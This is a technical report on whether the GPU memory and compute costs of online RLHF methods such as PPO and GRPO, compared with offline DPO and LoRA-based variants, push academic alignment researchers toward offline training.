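# The compute and memory costs of online RLHF as a barrier to academic alignment research

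## Online and offline preference training, and the argument about cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, and is a standard stage in making assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In classic RLHF, the model writes new answers throughout training, a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Methods that train on such fresh answers are called online methods. Offline methods, a cheaper alternative that has been popular since 2023, train on a fixed set of answers collected before training begins. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, often complain that online training costs too much for universities and that academics therefore study offline methods instead.

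### From sample answers to a reward

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating the process. Training on huge amounts of text gives the model broad knowledge but does little to control how the model uses it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy as a pipeline with three phases.

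The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good sample answers. Next, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human labellers say which of the two they prefer. Comparisons are easier to collect than marks out of ten, because people struggle to give consistent absolute ratings. A reward model then learns to turn these comparisons into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and its training assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference:

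$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. The chance that a labeller prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first answer scores one point higher.

Reinforcement learning is the last phase. The model in training, now called the policy, has to maximise this objective:

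$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ generated by the policy. The score $r_\phi(x,y)$ comes from the reward model, whose parameters $\phi$ are now fixed. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this phase. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

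Without the penalty, the policy could produce kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on and get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps the answers varied.

Most of the argument about cost comes from the $y\sim\pi_\theta$ in this formula. The average is over answers sampled from the current policy, and every update changes the policy, so answers sampled before an update are, strictly speaking, from a different model.

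### One step of PPO

The classic algorithm for this phase is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses four models, each typically a large language model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the PPO loop into generation, assessment and training.

During generation, the policy produces an answer to each prompt in a batch. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand sequential passes through the model.

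Evaluating answers is faster than generating them because a model can process finished text in one pass. The reward model gives each answer one score. The reference model computes the probability it would have given each token. The gap between these probabilities and the policy's own determines the KL penalty, which PPO subtracts from the reward token by token.

A single score for a whole answer does not show which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore uses a value model, also called the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the value model predicts 0.4 halfway through an answer and the final reward is 1.0, the advantage at that point is 0.6, and PPO should make the token that came next more likely. Most implementations use a smoother estimate that blends predictions from several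 positions.

The update then works on the following quantity for each token:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

$A$ is the advantage. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy of the policy that wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the update stops raising the probability of a token with positive advantage once that token is 20% more likely than it was when the answer was written. This limit matters because PPO can use each batch more than once. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on the subject, gives one to four updates per batch as common practice. PPO also updates the value model to bring its predictions closer to the rewards received. The policy then writes a new batch of answers, and the loop repeats.

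PPO trains two of its models, the policy and the value model, and only runs the other two. The reward model stays frozen to give the policy a fixed target. The value model has to be trained because it predicts the rewards of a policy that keeps changing. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, so removing the value model is an obvious way to save memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does this. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

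### How DPO avoids the loop

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer to the prompt, so it is too expensive to compute, and the formula looks useless in practice. But Rafailov and colleagues turn it round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy. Write $q^*(y)$ for the probability that $\pi^*$ gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. Then:

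$$r(x,y) = \beta\log q^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy and the reference model alone, where $q_\theta$ is the same ratio for the policy in training, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that the labeller rejected:

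$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log q_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is 50% for every pair. Suppose the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in the brackets becomes $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the implied chance rises to about 53%. Training increases this chance and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.

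DPO needs no separate reward model because the log-ratio of policy to reference serves as the reward. It needs no generation because the responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ are stored text. The policy only computes their probabilities, each in one pass, much as in supervised fine-tuning. DPO also needs no value model because it doesn't use reinforcement learning.

The RLHF objective averages over $y\sim\pi_\theta$, the policy's own answers, while the DPO loss averages over an existing dataset, $\mathcal{D}$. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that the two methods lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect. They add that a finite dataset cannot cover all prompts and answers, and that a policy can drift far from the model whose answers the dataset contains. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question.

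### Online, offline and the cases between

Whether preference training is online or offline depends on where the answers come from, not on the loss function, so the distinction is not the same as the one between PPO and DPO. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran online and offline training with the same loss function, a close relative of DPO's, and changed only the source of the answers.

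*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference between offline and online training as a matter of degree. Let $s$ be the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the policy that generates answers. An offline method never refreshes this copy, so $s$ is infinite. A fully online method refreshes it at every update, so $s = 1$. Semi-online methods fall in between, and the paper reports experiments with intervals of 5, 10 and 100. "On-policy" is stricter than "online" because it applies only when the answers come from exactly the policy about to be updated. PPO with four updates per batch is online, since a very recent copy generated the answers, but only the first update on each batch is strictly on-policy.

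DPO can be run online by repeating it on fresh samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which the current policy generates several answers per prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst become a preference pair, and the DPO loss updates the policy. This cycle repeats at every step. In another version, a language model judges the answers instead of a reward model. The loss is the same as in offline DPO, but the method is online by the definition above because the policy trains on its own current answers.

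Other papers use these terms more loosely. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, concede in a footnote that such methods are "only partially online", since the data arrive in batches. Dong and colleagues call their recipe online, but it gathers answers in large rounds and trains on each round before gathering the next, which makes it semi-online by this report's definition.

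A method usually classed as online can also be moved toward offline training. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained GRPO on answers from an outdated copy of the policy. Standard GRPO typically makes about four updates per batch of answers, so a run of 4,096 updates refreshes this copy about 1,024 times. Their variant refreshed it four times, which makes it much closer to offline training than DPO with a refresh every ten steps.

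The names of algorithms are therefore a poor guide to cost. What counts is which models a method needs and whether it generates text during training:

| Method | Models it trains | Models it only runs | Generates answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reference model, reward model | yes |
| GRPO | policy | reference model, reward model | yes |
| DPO on fresh answers | policy | reference model, reward model or judge | yes |
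| Offline DPO | policy | reference model | no |

Moving from PPO to DPO on fresh answers removes the value model but still requires generation. The change helps a laboratory that is short of memory, but may help very little if the laboratory is short of time. A longer refresh interval does not by itself reduce the number of answers needed. Tian and colleagues' four large batches supply as many updates as the 1,024 small ones, and mainly reduce switching between generation and training.

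Much of the recent evidence involves a variation in which a program replaces the reward model. This can be done where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. Training on such verifiable rewards uses no human preferences, so it is not strictly RLHF. It runs the same loop, so results about generation speed carry over to RLHF, but results about total memory carry over less well because a checking program uses almost no memory.

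### The argument in six premises

Complaints about the cost of RLHF are as old as its alternatives. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO partly as an escape from training several models and sampling from one of them inside the loop. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PPO's four models put heavy pressure on GPU memory (the memory of the graphics processors on which such training runs), especially for projects with few resources, and that open-source RLHF work remained "largely confined to the offline learning setting". Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, calls DPO a breakthrough in the accessibility of RLHF research, and recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce the full pipeline when it appeared. Put together and aimed at universities, the argument runs as follows:

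1. Online RLHF needs a great deal of GPU memory, because it holds up to four large models at once.
2. It needs a great deal of time, because the policy must write its answers token by token during training.
3. Academic researchers lack the hardware to meet these demands.
4. Neither better engineering nor programs that give academics computing power close the gap.
5. Academics therefore choose offline methods.
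6. Alignment research loses something by that choice.

This report tests each premise separately because any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Engineers might solve the memory problem without solving the time problem. Or the hardware gap might be real, but offline methods might be good enough that it doesn't matter.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least support so far. It is a causal claim, and DPO has advantages other than needing less compute. Lambert lists two alongside the lower compute, that DPO is easier to write from scratch and easier to get working. Dong and colleagues also complain about the effort PPO takes to tune. A researcher with unlimited hardware might still pick DPO for these reasons.

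The inference also leaves out online training without PPO. Dong and colleagues, a team from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, gave up PPO partly because of its cost. Instead of using a fixed dataset, they ran DPO in rounds on their model's new answers, with a trained preference model in place of human labellers. One team with a corporate partner proves little about universities in general, but it does show that a group can find PPO too expensive and still train online.

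## How much GPU memory the four models need

A PPO run with a 7-billion-parameter policy needs about 252 GB of GPU memory to hold its four models and the data for training two of them. Supervised fine-tuning of the same policy needs about 112 GB, and offline DPO about 126 GB. The first premise of the cost argument is therefore true of PPO, but it is much weaker for online training in general, because most of PPO's extra memory goes to the value model, which other online methods do not have.

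### Two bytes or sixteen

GPUs usually store each parameter of a frozen model as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so seven billion parameters take 14 GB (counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes).

Training the same model takes eight times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on training very large models, set out the usual way of counting. They assume the Adam optimizer, a standard algorithm for turning gradients into parameter updates. They also assume mixed precision, in which the GPU does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keeps 32-bit numbers where rounding would do harm. Each parameter then needs five stored numbers:

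| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Full-precision copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training needs the second copy of the weight because individual updates can be too small to change a 16-bit number. Just above 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a 16-bit weight of 1 changes nothing. The 32-bit copy accumulates such changes until they are large enough to show up in the 16-bit weight. Adam uses one of the two averages to smooth out noise in the gradient and the other to scale the step for each parameter.

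Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Its weights take only 3 GB, yet a 32 GB GPU could not train it with the standard software of the time. The five numbers stored for each parameter took up 24 GB, and the other data needed for training did not fit in the remaining 8 GB.

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still counts 16 bytes per parameter. This is a convention rather than a minimum, since some optimizers store less and some training runs use lower precision. But it allows a fair comparison between methods if it is applied to all of them.

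### PPO, GRPO and DPO with the same policy

If all four of PPO's models have 7 billion parameters, the sum in gigabytes is:

$$\underbrace{7\times 16}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{7\times 16}_{\text{value model}} + \underbrace{7\times 2}_{\text{reference}} + \underbrace{7\times 2}_{\text{reward model}} = 112+112+14+14 = 252$$

Removing models from this sum gives the totals for the other methods. The table's figures are for runs in which all models are the same size, and they exclude memory that depends on the text being processed.

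| Method | Bytes per policy parameter | 1 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36 | 36 GB | 252 GB | 2,520 GB |
| GRPO or DPO on fresh answers, with a reward model | 20 | 20 GB | 140 GB | 1,400 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | 18 | 18 GB | 126 GB | 1,260 GB |
| Offline DPO | 18 | 18 GB | 126 GB | 1,260 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty | 16 | 16 GB | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
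| Offline DPO with reference probabilities computed in advance | 16 | 16 GB | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16 | 16 GB | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the reference model's probabilities for those answers never change. A researcher can compute these probabilities once, save them and unload the reference model before training starts.

GRPO needs the reference model only for the KL penalty, and some recipes now drop both. Unsloth, a popular training library, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero by default and then loads no reference model, according to its *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*. Other recipes keep the penalty. An example for a 7-billion-parameter model in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the coefficient to 0.001, and even that small value requires holding another 14 GB of weights. Dropping the penalty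 is easier to defend when a program checks the answers, because there is no reward model for a drifting policy to exploit.

At 7 billion parameters, PPO needs 126 GB more than offline DPO: 112 GB for the value model and 14 GB for the reward model. GRPO with a reward model needs 14 GB, or 11%, more than offline DPO. With a verifiable reward, GRPO needs the same amount of memory as offline DPO. In the abstract that Hugging Face reproduces, DeepSeek says GRPO improves mathematical reasoning while "concurrently optimizing the memory usage of PPO".

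Researchers have to buy or borrow whole GPUs, so the number of cards matters more than the number of gigabytes. The next table gives the smallest number of 24, 48 and 80 GB cards that could hold each total, in that order:

| Method | 1 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 / 1 / 1 | 11 / 6 / 4 | 105 / 53 / 32 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 1 / 1 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 2 | 59 / 30 / 18 |
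| Offline DPO | 1 / 1 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 2 | 53 / 27 / 16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 3 / 2 | 47 / 24 / 14 |

These are lower bounds, because they leave almost no room for anything else and hold only if the software can split the models evenly across the cards. The simplest way of using several GPUs instead puts a complete copy of everything on each card and divides only the data. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that this method runs out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB cards, however many there are.

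Even so, the counts show where memory could push a researcher from online to offline training. At 1 billion parameters, every method fits on one 48 GB card. At 70 billion, even supervised fine-tuning needs fourteen 80 GB cards, and a standard server has eight. A group with only one such server can run neither PPO nor offline DPO at that size, so memory is no reason for it to choose DPO. By these counts, a group with 16 to 31 of the 80 GB cards could run offline DPO at that size but not PPO. For a group with one server or less, the choice of method matters most between 1 and 70 billion parameters. A single 80 GB card can hold a policy of about 2.2 billion parameters with PPO, 4 billion with GRPO and a reward model, and 4.4 billion with offline DPO. Compared with offline DPO, PPO roughly halves the size of model that a group can study, and GRPO reduces it by about a tenth.

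### Does PPO take four times the memory?

The four models need 252 GB, which is 2.25 times the 112 GB needed for supervised fine-tuning. The ratio is below four because two of the models are frozen and take 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

Even 2.25 is too high for many runs, since the reward and value models can be smaller than the policy. If their size is a fraction $f$ of the policy's, the ratio of PPO's memory to that of supervised fine-tuning is:

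$$\frac{(16+2) + f\,(16+2)}{16} = 1.125\,(1+f)$$

In *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 350-million-parameter reward and value models, so $f$ is about 0.27. With full training, the ratio would be about 1.4. A 7-billion-parameter policy with 1-billion-parameter reward and value models would need 144 GB, only slightly more than GRPO with a full-size reward model.

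Smaller models may perform worse. A weak reward model gives the policy a worse target, and a weak value model gives it noisier advantage estimates. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) kept all the models the same size for a fair comparison, and listed the ability to use a larger reward model as a benefit of their method.

Santacroce and colleagues also say that PPO needs over three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the figure of 2.25. Much of the difference comes from how their software divided the load. It spread the 12 bytes of 32-bit data over eight GPUs but kept full copies of the weights and gradients on each. On any one GPU, a trained model then takes $2+2+12/8 = 5.5$ bytes per parameter, while a frozen model still takes 2. PPO comes to 15 bytes and supervised fine-tuning to 5.5, a ratio of 2.7 before activations. (Their estimate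 of about 220 GB for full PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model is also per GPU and includes about 101 GB of activations, so it does not confirm the total of 252 GB.)

The four models need close to four times the memory of one only when training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is also the setup that needs the least memory. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves a model's own weights frozen, so nearly all the memory goes to 2-byte weights. Four separate 7-billion-parameter models then take about 56 GB, compared with 14 GB for one.

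### Activations and long answers

Unlike the totals so far, the memory for activations depends on how much text the policy writes. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer of a model computes. A frozen model can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them, but a model in training has to keep or recompute them, because training uses them again when it goes backward through the layers to calculate the gradients.

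Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up everything that one layer must keep, and arrived at this number of bytes:

$$s\,b\,h\left(34 + \frac{5\,a\,s}{h}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of tokens in a sequence (prompt and answer together), $b$ is the number of sequences the GPU processes at once, $h$ is the length of the vector that represents each token, and $a$ is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. The term with 34 grows in proportion to the sequence length. The other term grows with the square of the length because attention compares every token with every other.

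A single sequence needs the following amounts of memory in a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 32 heads. The figures are approximate because current models differ in detail from the design behind the formula.

| Tokens in the sequence | Keep everything | Recompute attention only | Recompute whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 9.9 GB | 4.6 GB | 0.3 GB |
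| 4,096 | 104 GB | 18 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 32,768 | 5,640 GB | 146 GB | 8.6 GB |

Recomputing only the attention results removes the squared term and adds little arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues put the increase at 2.7% for GPT-3. Modern attention software never stores the full grid of comparisons, so the middle column is a realistic starting point. Recomputing whole layers saves far more memory but adds 30–40% to training time.

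At 1,024 tokens, activations add little to PPO's 252 GB. At 32,768 tokens, the figure in the middle column exceeds the 112 GB that the policy itself needs. Such lengths are not unusual in work on reasoning. The Hugging Face recipe mentioned above allows answers of up to 32,768 tokens and samples 16 of them per prompt.

Long sequences also need memory for the model's scores for every possible next token, which take 4 bytes per vocabulary entry at each position. With a vocabulary of 150,000, about what the Qwen models use, one sequence of 32,768 tokens needs almost 20 GB for these scores, more than twice what the recomputed layers need. Korthikanti and colleagues could ignore this memory because their sequences of 2,048 tokens and vocabulary of 51,200 needed only 0.4 GB for the scores.

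Sampling 16 answers does not have to multiply any of these figures by 16, because the GPU can process the answers one at a time and add up their gradients before it updates the policy. This doesn't reduce the memory a single long answer needs, because its later tokens depend on its earlier ones.

Offline training has the same problem when its answers are equally long. DPO usually holds activations for two answers at once, because its loss compares a pair. But an offline researcher knows the length of every answer before training starts, while an online policy may start writing longer answers partway through. A cap on length prevents a crash, but it also cuts off answers before the policy finishes them.

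### Splitting one long answer

*MetroRLHF* (Cui and Cheng, 2025), a workshop paper from Microsoft Research, measured how much memory the policy update takes when answers are long, using one AMD GPU with 192 GB and sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose weights take 1.2 GB, peaked at 72.3 GiB (about 78 GB). An 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory. Both runs used LoRA, so gradients and optimizer data took up almost no memory, and nearly all of the peak came from processing the text.

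Their baseline appears to keep every activation, so the larger model's failure is less alarming than it sounds. By Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, recomputing whole layers would reduce that model's layer activations to about 10 GB, but would slow training.

MetroRLHF avoids most of this recomputation by reusing work from generation. As the policy writes an answer, it stores attention data for each token in what is known as the KV cache, so that later tokens can refer back to earlier ones. Training normally processes the whole sequence at once because it needs the same data. MetroRLHF takes the data from the cache and works through the answer in blocks, starting at the end:

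1. It runs the policy on the last block only, with the cache standing in for everything before it.
2. It computes the gradients for this block and frees the block's activations.
3. It also records how the block's loss depends on the cached data of earlier tokens.
4. It moves back one block and repeats the process, adding in what it recorded for that block.

Summing the gradients from each block gives the same result as processing the whole sequence at once. With blocks of about 1,000 tokens, the small model's peak memory fell from 72.3 to 12.2 GiB, but the time per sequence nearly doubled, from 2.48 to 4.82 seconds. Blocks of about 8,000 tokens needed 29.1 GiB and took only 4% longer than the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter model fitted in 37.2 GiB with the smallest blocks.

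The method reduces only activation memory, so a full PPO run would still need its 252 GB. The method also needs a cache from the current policy, which PPO has only for the first update on each batch. Online training has a memory advantage in this one respect, because offline DPO has no cache from generation and would have to compute one first.

### The peak depends on the stage

PPO does not use all of its models at the same moment. Besta and colleagues work out what each stage of the loop needs, with formulas that show how memory grows but leave out constant factors:

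| Stage | PPO | GRPO | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | policy, KV cache | policy, KV cache | none |
| Assessment | reference, reward and value models, small buffers | reference and reward models, small buffers | policy, reference model, activations |
| Training | policy, value model, activations | policy, activations | policy, activations |

Activation memory grows in proportion to $BK(S+T)Ld$ for $B$ prompts of length $S$ with $K$ answers each of length $T$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the length of the token vectors. The buffers in the assessment stage grow only with $BK(S+T)d$, because a frozen model can reuse the same buffer for each layer.

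If the stages take turns on the same GPUs and the software moves idle models off them, peak memory is that of the largest stage, not the sum of all the models. Besta and colleagues count a trained model as four times its parameters and do not convert this to bytes. At the 16 bytes per trained parameter used above, PPO's training stage needs 224 GB for a policy and value model of 7 billion parameters each. Moving the two frozen models off the GPUs, at 2 bytes per parameter, therefore saves only 28 of the 252 GB. GRPO's training stage needs 112 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning.

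Running the stages in parallel loses some of this saving. If one group of GPUs generates new answers while another trains, the generating group needs its own copy of the policy, which takes another 14 GB.

Zhou and colleagues measured when memory use peaks in two open-source RLHF programs, using four 24 GB GPUs. In the run they profiled in detail, memory use did peak during training. With GPT-2 in the other program, it peaked during inference.

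Zhou and colleagues also found that some memory is wasted in a way that parameter counts don't predict. Generation and training use memory blocks of different sizes, and switching between them leaves gaps too small to reuse. In the profiled run, which had every memory-saving option on, these gaps made up 6.2 GB of an 11.8 GB peak. Much of this waste comes from the online loop, since there was less of it when they trained the policy and value model on answers collected beforehand. A simple fix is to have the software release unused memory after each stage. This cut consumption by 25% on average in the runs where it helped, and made training about 2% slower.

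## Ways to fit online training into less memory

Most of PPO's 252 GB is avoidable. If a laboratory trains small adapters on top of one frozen 7-billion-parameter model, all four of PPO's models fit in about 17 GB, before activations. Offline DPO with adapters needs about 15 GB, so memory is almost no reason to choose DPO over PPO. Adapters only help if models learn as well with them as with full training, and the evidence for that is fairly good in mathematics but limited for human preferences. Researchers who need to train all of a model's weights have to save memory in other ways.

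### One frozen model in four roles

What LoRA adds to each frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Here $r$ is the rank of the adapter, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 32, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at the start of training.

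Only the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ need gradients and optimizer data. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports 87 million adapter parameters for Qwen 3 8B at rank 32, which take about 1.4 GB at 16 bytes each. The model's own weights still take 2 bytes per parameter, so training a 7-billion-parameter policy with a similar-sized adapter takes about 15 GB instead of 112 GB.

LoRA also lets models share weights. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so the policy with its adapter switched off is the reference model, and no second copy is needed. Similarly, the value model often starts as a copy of the reward model, and when it does, switching off its adapter gives back the reward model.

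In 2023, Santacroce and colleagues introduced Hydra-RLHF, a method in which all four models share one full set of weights. It first trains one model with two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a reward score. The training loss is the usual supervised loss on the preferred answer plus a tenth of the reward model's loss on the pair. PPO then adds two adapters to this model, one for the policy and one for the value model. With both adapters off, the first output layer gives the reference model's probabilities and the second gives the reward.

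For a 7-billion-parameter model with rank-32 adapters, the fixed memory works out as follows:

| Method | Full sets of weights | Adapters in training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, full training | 4 | none | 252 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, separate models | 4 | 2 | 59 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, frozen models recovered by switching adapters off | 2 | 2 | 31 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, everything on one model | 1 | 2 | 17 GB |
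| Offline DPO with LoRA | 1 | 1 | 15 GB |

Santacroce and colleagues measured something close to this with Llama 7B on 80 GB A100 GPUs. The models took 53.2 GB per GPU with ordinary LoRA and 15.9 GB with Hydra-RLHF. But total memory hardly differed, because they used the space they had saved to process four answers at a time instead of one:

| Method | Batch size | Models | Activations | Total | Time per sample |
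|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, full training (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | not measured |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 s |
| Hydra-RLHF | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 s |

The time per sample fell by 65%, entirely because generating and scoring answers took 4.88 seconds instead of 17.23. The update took about 1.5 seconds in both cases. With a batch size of one, Hydra-RLHF would probably have needed a little over 30 GB. Activations account for more than half of the drop in memory from 220 to 68 GB.

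GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers. Across four datasets, Hydra-RLHF won an average of 55.5% of its comparisons with the other methods, PPO with ordinary LoRA won 50.7%, and the supervised model won 48.6%. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that joint training produced a better reward model, so the higher win rate may have little to do with sharing weights during PPO. With a smaller model, OPT 1.3B, ordinary LoRA did better than Hydra-RLHF on two datasets, winning 56.6% against 52.3%. Joint training had already left this model worse than ordinary supervised training did (43.5% against 49.1%), perhaps because a model of that size has too little capacity for both tasks.

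There seems to be a limit to how much the models can share. A variant in which the policy and the value model used the same adapter won 46.5% of comparisons with Llama 7B, while the model it started from won 48.5%. The variant also saved hardly any memory compared with using two adapters.

Joint training also requires preference pairs at the supervised stage, which rules out ordinary datasets of single good answers. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) avoided this requirement by giving the reward model its own adapter. Working at SaluteDevices, a Moscow company, they ran PPO on models of 7 and 29 billion parameters. They kept only the supervised model in GPU memory as a full set of weights, and the policy, value model and reward model were adapters and output layers on top of it. At 29 billion parameters, four full models would need 1,044 GB by the usual count,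 while one frozen set of weights takes 58 GB. They also found no significant difference in quality between a reward model trained as an adapter and one trained in full.

### LoRA against full training

The main evidence that LoRA is good enough for reinforcement learning is *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines, which also sells LoRA training. Its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems with a simple online method and a program that checked the answers. They tried a range of learning rates for every rank and for full training, then compared the best results. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, even at rank 1. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3 8B had almost identical learning curves at all ranks and with full training.

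For LoRA to work well, the adapters have to cover all layers, particularly the large feed-forward layers that hold most of the parameters. Many earlier studies put them only on the attention layers. The learning rate also has to be higher, since the best one for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full training. Set up this way, LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full training per pass, because it skips the gradient of the full weight matrix. Hugging Face's guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce the results with a free training library.

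Thinking Machines had expected this result because reinforcement learning gives a model so little information. In supervised training, the model learns from every token of a sample answer. In their reinforcement learning runs, each answer received a single right-or-wrong reward, which carries at most one bit. About 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provide at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier work estimates that networks can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits, far more than the training provides.

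This reasoning applies to RLHF better than the experiments do. A reward model gives a score instead of a yes or no, but still only one per answer. If training could distinguish 256 levels of reward, each answer would supply up to 8 bits, for a total of about 2.6 million bits over the same run. That is still below the roughly 6 million that a rank-1 adapter could hold. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) supports the general idea. In its experiments, reinforcement learning worked with updates far smaller than a rank-1 adapter, and larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance.

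Even if LoRA has enough capacity, training may not use it well, and two later studies got worse results with LoRA. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Average accuracy was 40.5% before training, 44.9% after full training and 42.5% after training with LoRA at rank 32. At rank 1 it stayed at 40.5%, so the model had apparently learned nothing. They concluded that LoRA should no longer be used for this kind of training.

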